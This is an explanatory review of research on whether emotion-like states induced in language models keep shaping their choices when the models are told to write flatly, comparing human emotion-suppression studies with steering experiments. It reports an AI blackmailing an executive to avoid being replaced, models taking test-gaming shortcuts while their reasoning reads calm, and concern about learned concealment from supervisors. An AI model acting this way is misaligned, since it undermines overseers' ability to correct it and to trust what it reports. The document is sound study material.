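# Suppressing emotional wording while an induced affect-like state persists in language models

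## The experiment: induce an emotion, ask for flat wording, measure behaviour

Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT are language models trained to act as helpful assistants. They often write as if they had emotions, such as enthusiasm for a user's project, regret over a mistake, or frustration with a persistent bug. Researchers have begun to ask whether anything inside a model corresponds to these words, and whether it affects what the model does as well as how it sounds. One way to test this is to put a model in an emotional situation, instruct it to answer in flat, unemotional language, and check whether its decisions still differ from those it makes in a calm situation.

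### An invented trial

Suppose a researcher asks a model to write a short program and, after each of three attempts, tells it that the program failed. The researcher adds that a newer system will replace the model tomorrow, then gives a flat-wording instruction, which tells the model to reply in neutral language and not to express or mention any emotion. Finally, the researcher offers the model a choice between a sure 50 pounds and a coin toss that pays 110 pounds on heads and nothing on tails. The model replies in one neutral sentence that it takes the 50 pounds.

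That answer alone shows very little. The coin toss is worth 0.5 × 110 = 55 pounds on average, five more than the sure 50, but a cautious person might take the 50 in any mood. Models also vary from run to run, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. So the researcher repeats the trial many times and adds a calm version, in which all three programs work and nobody mentions a replacement. Suppose the model takes the coin toss in 80 of 100 calm runs and in 50 of 100 runs after the failures, with equally flat wording in both. Then something about the failures has changed the model's choices without showing in its wording. Persistence is the part of the effect that remains under the flat-wording instruction. To measure it, the researcher needs four conditions, with and without the emotional situation, each with and without the instruction.

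Real experiments come close to parts of this. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered models a sure sum S against a probability p of winning a larger sum G. The difference in expected value is

ΔEV = pG − S,

which in the invented trial is 5 pounds. They varied all three quantities, counted how often the model gambled, and fitted the curve

P(gamble) = σ(τ·ΔEV + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

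The function σ converts any number into a probability. The parameter τ measures how closely choices follow expected value, and b measures a general bias towards or away from gambling. An emotion could change either parameter. A model in a fear-like condition might accept gambles only when they offer a few pounds more, or its choices might no longer depend on the stakes. A trial with a single pair of amounts cannot distinguish these two effects.

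The prompts in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) describe a choice the model is about to make between two shapes, with an even chance of winning a sum in pounds. The model must rate how it will feel from −50 to 50, using a single number and no other text. This format leaves no room for emotional words, so the wording stays flat without any instruction about emotion.

### Induction, wording and behaviour

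The induction is whatever researchers do to bring about an emotional condition. In the invented trial, it is the three failures and the news of the replacement.

The wording is everything the model writes, including the step-by-step reasoning that many models produce before they answer. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that models tend towards neutral, professional replies by default, but that a one-line standing instruction ("You are very emotional") was enough to shift the style. An instruction to write flatly may work only partly. A reply such as "I will take the safe option, given how today has gone" contains no emotion word but still carries a trace of the failures. Such traces are leakage, and a researcher who overlooks them will overestimate how flat the answer is.

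Behaviour is scored by what the model does, regardless of tone. The simplest measure is a choice between two options. Measuring risk taking requires gambles, either single ones or a longer game. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the Iowa Gambling Task, a psychology card game in which the player starts with a $2,000 loan and draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose money in the long run, while the other two pay $50 a card and make money. The score is the number of draws from good decks minus the number from bad ones. Emotional scenes did not significantly change the models' play on average, though in some settings anger made them less sensitive to penalties. Since an induced emotion may have no effect on behaviour, the experiment has to establish that effect before testing whether it persists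 under flat wording.

Refusal is the share of requests that a model declines, and it can also change with emotion. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model refused more often after researchers added internal patterns for anger, fear, joy and three other emotions. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, or of its programs that work. These measures can change independently, so a model could gamble less after the three failures and still write code as well as before.

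### Tokens, context and activations

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for Claude models. The context window is all the text a model can refer to while it writes, and Anthropic includes the response in progress. Current flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. Each new turn of a conversation sends the whole window through the model again.

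In the invented trial, when the model chooses between the 50 pounds and the coin toss, its context window still contains the three failure messages, the news of the replacement and its own earlier replies. The flat-wording instruction can keep new emotional words out of the window, but it cannot remove what the researcher has already written or any unhappy reply the model gave before the instruction arrived.

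The Luo Lab at Stanford describes a language model's activations as a large set of intermediate numbers that the model uses to compute its output. Each layer produces activations for every token, and the model can use those of earlier tokens when it processes later ones. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the activations, meaning a particular pattern of higher and lower values across thousands of numbers.

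An emotion vector is such a direction for one emotion concept. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. They had the model write stories in which a character feels a given emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics, and forbade it to use the emotion word or a direct synonym. Then they recorded the activations while the model processed each story, averaged them from the fiftieth token onwards, and computed for each emotion e

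v_e = (average over stories about e) − (average over all emotions).

To reduce noise, the researchers also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral conversations. In one check, a user reports taking a painkiller, and only the dose changes between messages. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors therefore respond to what a situation means, even when the text contains no emotional language.

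Steering uses a vector to intervene. While the model runs, researchers replace its activations h at chosen layers with

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. A negative α subtracts the vector. Sofroniew and colleagues express strength relative to the usual size of the activations, so a strength of 0.05 adds a push about one twentieth as large as the activations themselves.

### Three kinds of induction

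Emotional text is the easiest way to induce an emotion. Ho and colleagues had each model write a short scene that would evoke an emotion without naming it, then placed the scene in the conversation as the model's own statement. Other researchers put a sentence such as "Your career is completely ruined" before an unrelated task. But a model may treat emotional text as a request to play a part. Tak and colleagues found that models induced this way reasoned neutrally *about* the emotion, concluding that the user wanted a show of fear and that they should therefore avoid gambles. Steering gave the reasoning itself an emotional tone.

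Events in the conversation can induce an emotion without any mention of how the model should feel. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) rejected the answers of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Several indicators of frustration rose, and the rate at which the model looked up an answer key increased by 38 percentage points. The invented trial also relies on events, and both of them have real counterparts in the work of Sofroniew and colleagues. In one scenario, the "desperate" vector became more active as a model's code kept failing its tests. In another, a model acting as an email assistant learned that a new system would soon replace it. However, events also give the model information. A model that has just failed three times has some reason to change its approach, so it could become more cautious without any emotion being involved.

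Steering is the most precise of the inductions because it leaves the incoming text unchanged, but it is also the most artificial. Jhaveri and colleagues reviewed nine earlier studies and concluded that states arising from ordinary conversation are weaker than steered ones. A steering experiment can show what a direction does at a given strength, but not whether three failed programs would ever push the activations that far. Steering also doesn't guarantee flat wording, since a steered model may write in a changed tone and then respond to its own words.

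### What an affect-like state is

An affect-like state is an internal condition of a model that shifts its behaviour as an emotion would shift a person's. In the invented trial, attributing such a state to the model would mean that the failures caused a condition inside it, that this condition made it less likely to choose the coin toss, and that the condition would also affect related behaviour, such as how soon the model gives up on a hard problem. A drop in gambling on one bet is weak evidence for all of this. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore ask whether several measures agree and whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that induced it.

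The experiment leaves open whether the model feels anything. In *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the philosopher Iwan Williams similarly defines functional pleasant and unpleasant states by their causal role, "whether or not they are consciously experienced". Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" and also state that these do not imply any subjective experience.

Even the causal claim is open to dispute. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear because a character in a story is afraid, or because the user is. An active fear vector therefore does not by itself show that the fear belongs to the model. Williams argues that existing experiments do not adequately separate states of this kind from preferences, value judgements and role-play. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that the emotion representations in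 Claude alter its output but do not reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in living creatures. "Affect-like" is a weaker term than "emotion", which is a reason to prefer it.

### Two readings of a shifted choice

On the masking view, flat wording hides an affect-like state that still influences the model's choices. Similarly, people who follow display rules, the social norms about which emotions one may show, can stay angry while acting polite. On the imitation view, the model is continuing emotional text, either by following on from its own emotional words or by predicting what a character in that situation would do, and no state of its own causes the behaviour.

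Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a programming task with an impossible time limit. The only way to meet it was a shortcut that worked on the test cases but would fail on other inputs. Without steering, the model took the shortcut in 30% of runs. With the "desperate" vector added at a strength of 0.05, it took the shortcut in every run. An example transcript showed no clear sign of desperation, and Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), calls the reasoning "composed and methodical". Nobody had asked the model for neutral wording, so the experiment doesn't show what an instruction to write flatly would do. It does show that a model's choices can shift while its text stays calm, which matters to anyone who supervises a model by reading what it writes.

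Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, kept all the visible text identical so that it could not explain differences in a model's choices. They steered the model only while it processed passages about one of two meaningless "zones", then switched the steering off and asked the model to pick a zone. In five of seven models, the choice followed the hidden steering.

So far, asking the model has not revealed the induced state. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, steered Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, along a direction for pain and let it choose between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% when steered along a direction for sadness. When Ferrara asked the model in separate tests whether anything had changed, it named pain in none of 2,880 steered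 trials, although a simple classifier could identify the condition from its activations.

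## The view that flat wording masks a state that still acts

People can hide a feeling without getting rid of it. An insulted waiter may answer politely and still be careless with the next order. According to the masking view, a language model told to use flat wording can likewise keep an affect-like state that still influences what it does. Much of the view's appeal comes from psychology, where researchers have asked people to hide their feelings and measured what remained.

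### Display rules, acting and reappraisal

In 1969 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen described display rules and listed four ways of following one. A person can exaggerate an emotion, tone it down, look neutral, or cover it with the signs of a different emotion, as when a losing finalist smiles at the winner. Ekman and Friesen called only the last of these "masking". A model instructed to use flat wording is being told to look neutral, so "masking" has a looser meaning in the masking view than in their work.

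In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild described flight attendants whose employer's display rules called for warmth towards passengers. Some only put on the smile, which Hochschild called surface acting. Others tried to change the feeling itself, for instance by imagining the cabin as their living room and the passengers as guests, which she called deep acting. Passengers might not notice the difference, but angry attendants who are only surface acting are still angry, and the anger can affect what they do in other ways. The masking view treats flat wording as surface acting. If the instruction to avoid emotional wording produced something more like deep acting, the model's choices would return to normal along with its tone.

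The psychologist James Gross studied a similar distinction experimentally. In his account, an emotion begins when a person evaluates a situation. The evaluation sets off tendencies to feel, act and react physically, which the person can still modify before they show. Reappraisal changes the evaluation. Gross (2002), in *Emotion regulation*, gives the example of treating a job interview as a chance to learn about the company. Suppression leaves the evaluation unchanged and holds back the outward signs, as when a parent hides anxiety while leaving a child at kindergarten.

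### What remains when people hide a feeling

In 1993, Gross and Levenson tested emotional suppression by showing people a disgusting film. They asked some viewers only to watch and others to behave so that an observer could not tell they felt anything. Those who hid their reactions showed less on their faces, moved less and had slower heart rates, but other measures pointed to more activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for effort or danger. They reported feeling as much emotion as those who only watched.

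Gross (1998), in *Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation*, added reappraisal to the comparison. He showed a 64-second close-up of an arm amputation to 120 students in three groups of 40. One group just watched. He asked the reappraisal group to adopt "a detached and unemotional attitude" and concentrate on the technical side of the operation, so that they would feel nothing. He asked the suppression group to try not to show any feelings they had. Coders who did not know the instructions rated the students' faces, while sensors recorded their physical reactions. The table gives the average change from before the film.

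| Measure during the film | Watching | Reappraisal | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disgust, as rated by coders | 2.30 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Skin conductance | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Finger pulse amplitude | −3.25 | −2.70 | −6.08 |

Skin conductance rises as people sweat, and finger pulse amplitude falls as blood vessels narrow, so both point to a stronger sympathetic response under suppression. The watching and reappraisal groups did not differ significantly on either measure. Students who reappraised reported a smaller rise in disgust than those who only watched. Students who suppressed looked the calmest of the three groups, but they reported about as much disgust as those who only watched.

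Participants could end the film by saying "stop", which comes close to a measure of choice. Four people in the suppression group, three in the watching group and none in the reappraisal group did so, and Gross replaced those seven with other students. Seven cases are too few to settle anything (p = 0.07), but the pattern matches what the masking view predicts, since people who hid their disgust were about as likely to act on it as people who showed it.

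Gross and Levenson's later study, *Hiding feelings* (1997), addresses whether the physical reaction came only from the effort of keeping still. They showed sad, neutral and amusing films to 180 women and asked half of them to hide their reactions. Suppression reduced expressive behaviour during all three films, but it increased sympathetic activity only during the sad and amusing ones. Holding back behaviour such as yawning and lip biting during the neutral film had no measurable physical effect, so the reaction depended on there being an emotion to hide.

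The same study also limits the comparison with models, because suppressing the signs of a pleasant emotion did weaken the feeling. Women who hid their reactions reported less amusement than those who did not. Gross notes that earlier experiments on smiling and pride had similar results, and that nobody had yet explained the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. If models resembled people in this way, an instruction to use flat wording might leave a fear-like state intact but weaken a cheerful one.

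Even for unpleasant emotions, the finding is less settled than it once was. *Conceal and Don't Feel as Much?* (2024) points out that earlier experiments did not consistently compare suppression with a control condition in the same people. PsyPost's *Expressive suppression can effectively reduce negative emotions under specific conditions* describes a reanalysis by Jones and colleagues that makes this comparison in 163 people aged 18 to 88, who viewed unpleasant pictures while reappraising, suppressing or regulating their emotions however they liked. As the article's title indicates, suppression sometimes reduced the feeling. Hiding an unpleasant emotion seems to leave most of it in place, but perhaps not all.

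### From hidden feelings to risky choices

A feeling that survives suppression need not affect decisions. Renata Heilman and colleagues examined whether it does in 2010, using film clips that induced fear or disgust. A student's summary of their work, *Effects of Emotion Regulation on Risk Aversion* (2019), describes 60 participants in six groups. Each group watched clips for one of the two emotions and was told to reappraise its feelings, told to suppress them, or given no instructions about them. The participants then played two games of risk, the Iowa Gambling Task and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task. In the second, each pump of a virtual balloon earns money, but the player loses the money if the balloon bursts.

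Reappraisal reduced fear and disgust. People who reappraised took more risks in the balloon task and did better in the part of the Iowa task where players are only beginning to sense which decks are good. According to the summary, suppression neither reduced the emotions nor increased risk taking. In a second study, Heilman and colleagues looked at negative emotions that people already had. These emotions made people more cautious in the balloon task, but less so if they used reappraisal without being told to.

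This is the closest human counterpart to the experiment on models, and it fits the masking view, but it is a small study. It had 60 participants, 56 of them women, with ten in each of six groups. With so few people, failing to find a difference between suppression and no instruction does not show that the two are equivalent. No group saw a neutral film, so the first study also can't show how much of the caution came from fear or disgust, or how much of that effect survived suppression.

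In *The effect of emotion regulation on risk-taking and decision-related activity*, Morawetz, Mohr and colleagues (2019) found that reappraisal changed risk taking in the opposite direction. On each trial, participants saw an unpleasant or neutral picture and then chose between an investment with a fixed 5% return and a riskier one. Before some of the unpleasant pictures, the researchers asked them to distance themselves, for example by thinking that the scene was not real. In a behavioural experiment with 22 people, distancing made participants feel better than simply looking, but it also made them choose the safe investment slightly more often (effect size 0.24). If the unpleasant feeling had made them cautious, reducing it should have made them bolder. They were also more cautious after distancing than after a neutral picture. One possible explanation is that regulating an emotion itself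 affects choice, whatever happens to the feeling.

The instruction "Answer in neutral, professional language" could have this kind of side effect, making a model choose like a cautious professional even when nothing upsetting has happened. The invented trial can detect this because one of its four conditions gives the instruction after three successful programs.

*Emotion Regulation and Behavior in an Individual Decision Trading Experiment* covers both suppression and reappraisal in people making trades, whereas Morawetz and colleagues did not test suppression. Those who suppressed had higher physiological arousal, and those who reappraised had lower arousal. Reappraisal also strengthened the influence of arousal on choices that maximised expected value, particularly after losses. Suppression had no similar effect, which means the traders who suppressed were more aroused when they made decisions,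 and suppressing did not change how that arousal affected them.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating all unpleasant emotions alike. Kusev, Purser and colleagues (2017) found no consensus on whether negative emotion makes people more or less willing to take risks in *Understanding Risky Behavior*, a review that Heilman co-wrote. They discuss a theory that the direction depends on how each emotion leads a person to judge the situation. Fear goes with pessimistic judgements and cautious choices, while anger goes with optimism and risk seeking. A researcher who wants to show that a model is masking fear should therefore say beforehand which way fear ought to move its choices, because otherwise almost any shift could count as support.

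### The argument for language models

Applied to models, the masking view rests on two premises:

- An induction produces an internal representation of an emotion, and this representation influences both the model's wording and its choices.
- A flat-wording instruction changes the wording but leaves the representation as it was.

If both are true, the model's choices should still shift when its wording is flat. The argument also takes for granted that the representation can reach the choice without passing through emotional words. A simple equation makes this explicit. Let s be the strength of the representation, a its direct effect on the choice, w how much of the emotion gets into the wording, and b the effect of that wording on the choice. The induction then shifts the choice by

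s(a + wb).

When a model fully obeys an instruction to write flatly, it uses no emotional words, so any remaining shift in its choices depends on the strength of the state and how much the state affects choices directly. The masking view holds that this direct effect is well above zero and that the state stays about as strong. If instead the model's own emotional words push its later choices through imitation, the state has no direct effect and the shift disappears along with the words.

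Suppose the three failures in the invented trial lower the share of coin tosses by 40 percentage points without the instruction and by 30 with it, so three quarters of the effect persists. The missing 10 points could mean that a quarter of the effect ran through emotional words, or that none of it did and the instruction weakened the state by a quarter. Both explanations fit the choices, so telling them apart requires measuring s inside the model.

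There is good evidence that one representation can influence both wording and choice. Sofroniew and colleagues computed which words each emotion vector directly makes more likely in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The "desperate" vector favoured "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector favoured "grief" and "tears". To test whether these vectors also affect preferences, they wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between pairs of them by answering A or B. They used the answers to give each activity an Elo score, a rating that rises as the activity wins more comparisons.

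Next they steered the model with an emotion vector while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that started with an even chance of winning a comparison would win about 77% of the time after gaining 212 points and about 15% after losing 303. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that were more active for preferred activities without steering also tended to increase preference more when used for steering (a correlation of 0.85).

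The model answered with a single letter, so none of this effect came from emotional words it wrote. However, the researchers applied the steering to the descriptions of the options, which may have made an activity look more attractive without putting the model in anything like a better mood. The masking view is about a broader kind of influence, like the way an angry person treats unrelated choices differently as well as disliking an option marked with anger.

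A second piece of evidence comes from the programming experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues, in which adding the "desperate" vector led to cheating that sometimes read as calm. They report that subtracting the "calm" vector increased cheating about as much, but the model then wrote outbursts in capital letters and celebrated when the tests passed. The amount of emotion in the text was thus a poor guide to how much the model cheated. In the equation, a appears to be above zero, at least under steering.

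Sofroniew and colleagues also suggest why wording and choice would share a representation. Language models first learn by predicting human writing, and a desperate character in a story both talks and acts differently from a calm one, so a single representation of desperation helps predict the character's speech and actions. Later training teaches the model to write as an assistant, and the researchers compare it to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. Method acting is close to what Hochschild called deep acting. The comparison also fits views other than masking, because a model could predict a character's choices without being in any state of its own.

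### Does the instruction leave the state alone?

This view's weakest premise is that an instruction to use flat wording changes only the wording. The instruction is part of the model's context, so it may also alter the emotion representation.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors mainly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current text and to what the model is about to write, rather than tracking how the assistant is doing over time. They found no evidence of an emotional state held in persistent neural activity, although the model can look back at emotion representations from earlier in the conversation. These findings give a specific reason to doubt that flat wording masks a state that still acts. If the vectors partly reflect the upcoming text, an instruction that makes this text neutral could weaken them directly. That would lower s, and the choices might return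 to normal without anything being masked.

The position of the instruction could also matter. In a standard chat model, the activations for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the three failures come first, a later instruction can't change how the model represented them, only how it uses those representations when it writes the answer. An instruction at the start of the conversation can affect the representations themselves, which makes something like reappraisal possible. A researcher could compare the two orders. More persistence when the instruction comes last would fit the masking view, though it might also result from unhappy replies the model had already written before the instruction arrived.

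The content of the instruction may matter even more. Gross gave both groups their instructions before the amputation film, but he asked one group to change their view of the operation and the other to hide their reactions. "Do not express emotion in your answer" resembles his suppression instruction, while "stay calm and look at this objectively" resembles reappraisal. Prompts can easily mix the two. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, used a reassuring prompt that described Google's Gemma model as "naturally calm and centered" and not taking criticism personally. A prompt like this encourages the model to see the situation differently, so if its choices then returned to normal, that would be little evidence about whether an instruction purely about wording hides a state.

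Gross points out that people in his control groups were free to regulate their emotions, so he probably underestimated the effect of an instruction. The same problem may arise when comparing a flat-wording instruction with no instruction in chat models. They tend to reply neutrally by default, so they may be following something like a display rule even without an instruction. A small difference between the two conditions may therefore mean only that the model was already writing flatly.

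### The warning about concealment

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic warn that training a model not to express emotion might leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to mask them. They call this "a form of learned deception" and worry that it could spread to other behaviour. A model that learned to write calmly while a desperation-like state affected its code might also become less open about other things. They would prefer models that show such states, and they suggest monitoring emotion vectors as an early warning of bad behaviour.

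Human emotion regulation has a similar drawback. Gross observes that people can learn from someone's angry expression that they have caused offence, which gives them a chance to apologise. If the angry person hides it, the others may not notice and may continue the offending behaviour. Flat wording could mislead a model's supervisor in the same way.

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders give a related but narrower warning. Gemma often produced distressed replies when they repeatedly rejected its answers, so they trained it to respond more calmly. The training reduced internal signs of negative emotion as well as outward ones. They caution, however, that in more capable models, removing expressed emotion without dealing with its causes might not be enough to avoid risks to safety and welfare. They do not predict that the model would learn to deceive. William Saunders is an author of both papers, so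 the two warnings are not independent.

Both concern training, which changes the model permanently, whereas an instruction changes only the model's input. Training on many examples could teach a model to conceal a state even if a single instruction had no such effect. An instruction could also leave in place a state that longer training would remove. A result about one therefore may not apply to the other.

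### Activations in place of bodily signs

One objection to the masking view is that the human evidence for it depends on having a body. Gross and Levenson could tell hidden disgust from absent disgust because people sweated, their blood vessels narrowed, and they reported how they felt. A language model has no skin or pulse, and its reports are not much help either, since Ferrara's steered model never named the pain pattern that was affecting its choices. Without such signs, a model with a masked state could look the same as a model with none.

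Defenders of the masking view can reply that activations could take the place of bodily signs. If the "afraid" or "desperate" vector is as active with a flat-wording instruction as without one, that would be evidence that the state has survived. Researchers already use brain imaging in a similar way with people. Scientist Live describes a study of women who used both reappraisal and suppression. Reappraisal produced rapid activity in the prefrontal cortex, then reduced activity in the amygdala and insula, which are involved in emotional experience. Suppression reduced the disgust shown on the women's faces but had a markedly different effect on brain activity.

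Activations are in some ways better evidence than sweat, because researchers can look for a particular emotion at each token. But researchers need to decide which human measurement the activations are replacing. In Gross's experiment, reappraisal reduced felt disgust without changing the physical response, while suppression increased the physical response without changing felt disgust. The physical signs seem to have followed the effort of hiding an emotion more closely than the amount of emotion. An ordinary emotion vector is a candidate for measuring the state. An emotion deflection vector, which is active when the context implies an emotion that the text does not express, is closer to a sign of hiding. That sign should appear when the instruction follows three failures and, as with the neutral film, be absent when it follows three successes.

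Even a vector that stays active might have no effect on the choice. Researchers can test this in a model, which Gross could not do with his students. They can keep the failures and the flat-wording instruction, subtract the "desperate" vector, and offer the coin toss again. If the model again accepts the toss in about 80 of 100 runs, as it did in the calm version, the vector probably caused the shift. If it still accepts in only 50, something else caused the shift, perhaps what the model reasonably concluded from the failures.

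## The view that the model only continues emotional text

If subtracting the "desperate" vector brought the coin tosses back to about 80 in 100 runs, that would show that the representation caused the shift, but it might still not be a state of the model's own. A model that represents desperation in order to write desperate characters could use the same representation to continue a conversation in which an assistant has failed three times, and the imitation view holds that this is all that happens.

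The view has two versions. In word-driven imitation, the model writes anxious words and then makes choices that fit them. In character-driven imitation, it predicts what a person in that situation would do, whatever the person says. Flat wording should therefore remove the anxious choices if the imitation is word-driven, but not if it is character-driven.

### Prediction and role-play

Both versions draw on the role-play account of chat models by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They start from what a language model computes. Given the tokens w₁ to wₙ so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token,

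P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ).

The software draws one token from the model's probability distribution over next tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This procedure can produce emotional behaviour without any explicit reference to goals or feelings, because the training text includes novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews in which people who face threats or rejection behave in recognisable ways.

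On this account, a chat begins with text hidden from the user that sets the scene and describes the assistant. The model continues the text as someone fitting that description would. The conversation then adds to the description or overrides it, so a user can lead the model into a different role, deliberately or by accident. Shanahan and colleagues use this to explain the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023, when users reported that it had threatened blackmail, professed love and expressed existential woes. The love triangle is a familiar plot, so the right conversation will lead the model to play a rejected lover. The model can likewise play an AI that attacks people to protect itself, a familiar character from science fiction.

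Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre who works out the part along the way. At any moment the text fits many possible characters, and each new line rules some out. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't pick one. It gives yes-or-no answers that are consistent with its earlier answers, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well.

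### Word-driven imitation

An emotion could work like the object in the game. Suppose that after the second failure in the invented trial the model writes, "I'm sorry, I keep getting this wrong, and I'm worried about the next attempt." The model need not have been in a worried state before it wrote that sentence, just as it had not chosen an object before it gave its answers. But the sentence is still in the context window when the researcher offers the coin toss. People who write such things tend to avoid risks afterwards, so taking the sure 50 pounds becomes the more likely continuation. If the model had written something cheerful instead, it would have gambled as usual.

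This view is attractive because it assumes so little. Language models continue in the style of earlier text in every kind of task. This tendency would also explain why a model's distress can build over a conversation, since each anxious line makes the next one more likely.

A neutral final answer is not enough to rule out the view that the model only continues emotional text. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot playing twenty questions could commit to one object by recording it in an internal monologue hidden from the player. Similarly, a model can write anxious sentences in its step-by-step reasoning and then give a neutral answer that fits them. A fair test therefore requires the reasoning to be as neutral as the answer.

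There is already some reason to doubt that emotional wording alone explains the model's behavior. When Ho and colleagues placed emotional scenes in the conversation as the model's own statements, its card play did not change significantly on average. This is weak evidence, because a scene about someone's fear is not the same as an admission of worry. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages to which a helpful assistant would respond with a different emotion from the user's, such as a cheerful report of ignoring chest pains. They then measured Claude's emotion vectors on the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins. These values correlated more strongly with the values during the first 20 tokens of the reply (0.87) than values from the end of the user's message did (0.59). Claude therefore represents much of a reply's emotional tone before it writes any of it. This representation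 may only be a forecast of the coming words, but because it exists before them, it could also affect a choice even if those words are never written.

### Character-driven imitation

A frightened person can still sound calm, so a model that predicts what such a person would do can predict a cautious choice and a calm sentence together. Shanahan and colleagues mostly discuss what a model says, but they extend the account to actions. A chatbot with access to email or a bank account may use that access as its character would, including when the character has a survival instinct.

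The blackmail experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues can naturally be read as a model continuing emotional text. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played Alex, an AI that handles a company's email. Alex learns that a new system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the "calm" vector raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced the rate to zero.

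Other emotions changed how Alex misbehaved as well as how often. Strong steering towards anger made Alex reveal the affair to the whole company, which lost the leverage that blackmail depends on. Subtracting the "nervous" vector made Alex confident, with few moral reservations, and Alex blackmailed more often. The furious employee and the cool schemer are both stock characters, so a model that only continues emotional text could produce them. The masking view can explain the same results, because these characters are familiar from how people with these emotions behave.

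Character-driven imitation can even produce persistence of any size. If the text so far fits several characters c, the chance of a gamble is an average over them:

P(gamble | text) = Σ P(c | text) × P(gamble | c).

Take two characters in the invented trial, one shaken by the failures and one not. Suppose the shaken character would take the coin toss 40% of the time and the unshaken one 80%. Without a flat-wording instruction, the model's unhappy replies make it plain that the character is shaken, so it gambles in 40% of runs. A neutral reply fits an unshaken person, but it also fits a shaken one who is hiding it. If the shaken character keeps three quarters of the probability, the model gambles in

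0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80% = 50%

of runs. Compared with 80% in the calm version, the failures lower the rate by 40 points without the instruction and by 30 with it. Three quarters of the effect persists, exactly as in the earlier example of masking. Shanahan and colleagues do not claim that a model literally stores a list of characters with probabilities, and the calculation doesn't need one. It only requires the model's choices to come out as if it did.

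On this account, the wording of the instruction would matter, but for a different reason than in Gross's experiments. "Do not express any emotion" implies that there is an emotion to hold back, so the model may keep writing as a character who is still shaken. "Use a neutral, professional style" is an ordinary instruction that doesn't imply an emotion, so the model might write as a calm character instead. If the affect-like state persisted more under one instruction than the other, the difference might therefore come from the story each instruction suggests.

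### Characters who hide their feelings

The model's training text contains many examples of people concealing emotion. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, the butler Stevens keeps serving his employer's guests on the evening his father dies upstairs. His narration stays composed, and the reader learns how upset he is only when others remark on how he looks. A model that can continue such a passage can write flat wording for a character who is hiding a feeling, and can even include the signs that reveal it.

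Claude wrote something similar in one of the blackmail runs with the "calm" vector subtracted. In its private reasoning, Alex panics about being "MURDERED" while reminding itself to make its emails look normal ("Be professional. Be normal."). Anyone who saw only the emails might miss the panic. But the hidden emotion is written out in the reasoning, as a writer would portray a character masking panic, so the run doesn't show that a model can conceal something it never writes down.

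Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, tested whether models choose concealment to suit a character. They took 500 short descriptions of emotional events and added another person to each, which gave the narrator a reason to control the reaction. In one of them, bullies target the narrator at work while a newer coworker watches. The model then chooses among three endings:

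- **Surface acting:** the narrator gives a short laugh, but their hands shake once against the desk.
- **Deep acting:** the narrator reflects that the bullies' words are about the bullies' own problems, and answers in an even voice.
- **Genuine expression:** the narrator steps back and tells them to stop, with a breaking voice.

Five models answered as each of 50 fictional characters. Saim and Jiang described the characters' personalities in two ways, with ratings from members of the public and with the model's own in-character answers to a questionnaire. Deep acting was the most common choice in eight of the ten combinations of model and description. On 50 of the scenarios, Saim and Jiang also compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4's choices when it was given no character, only a character's name and the work it comes from, or only the personality ratings.

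| Ending chosen by GPT-5.4 | No character | Name only | Ratings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface acting | 10.0% | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Deep acting | 68.0% | 36.6% | 36.9% |
| Genuine expression | 22.0% | 34.0% | 42.6% |

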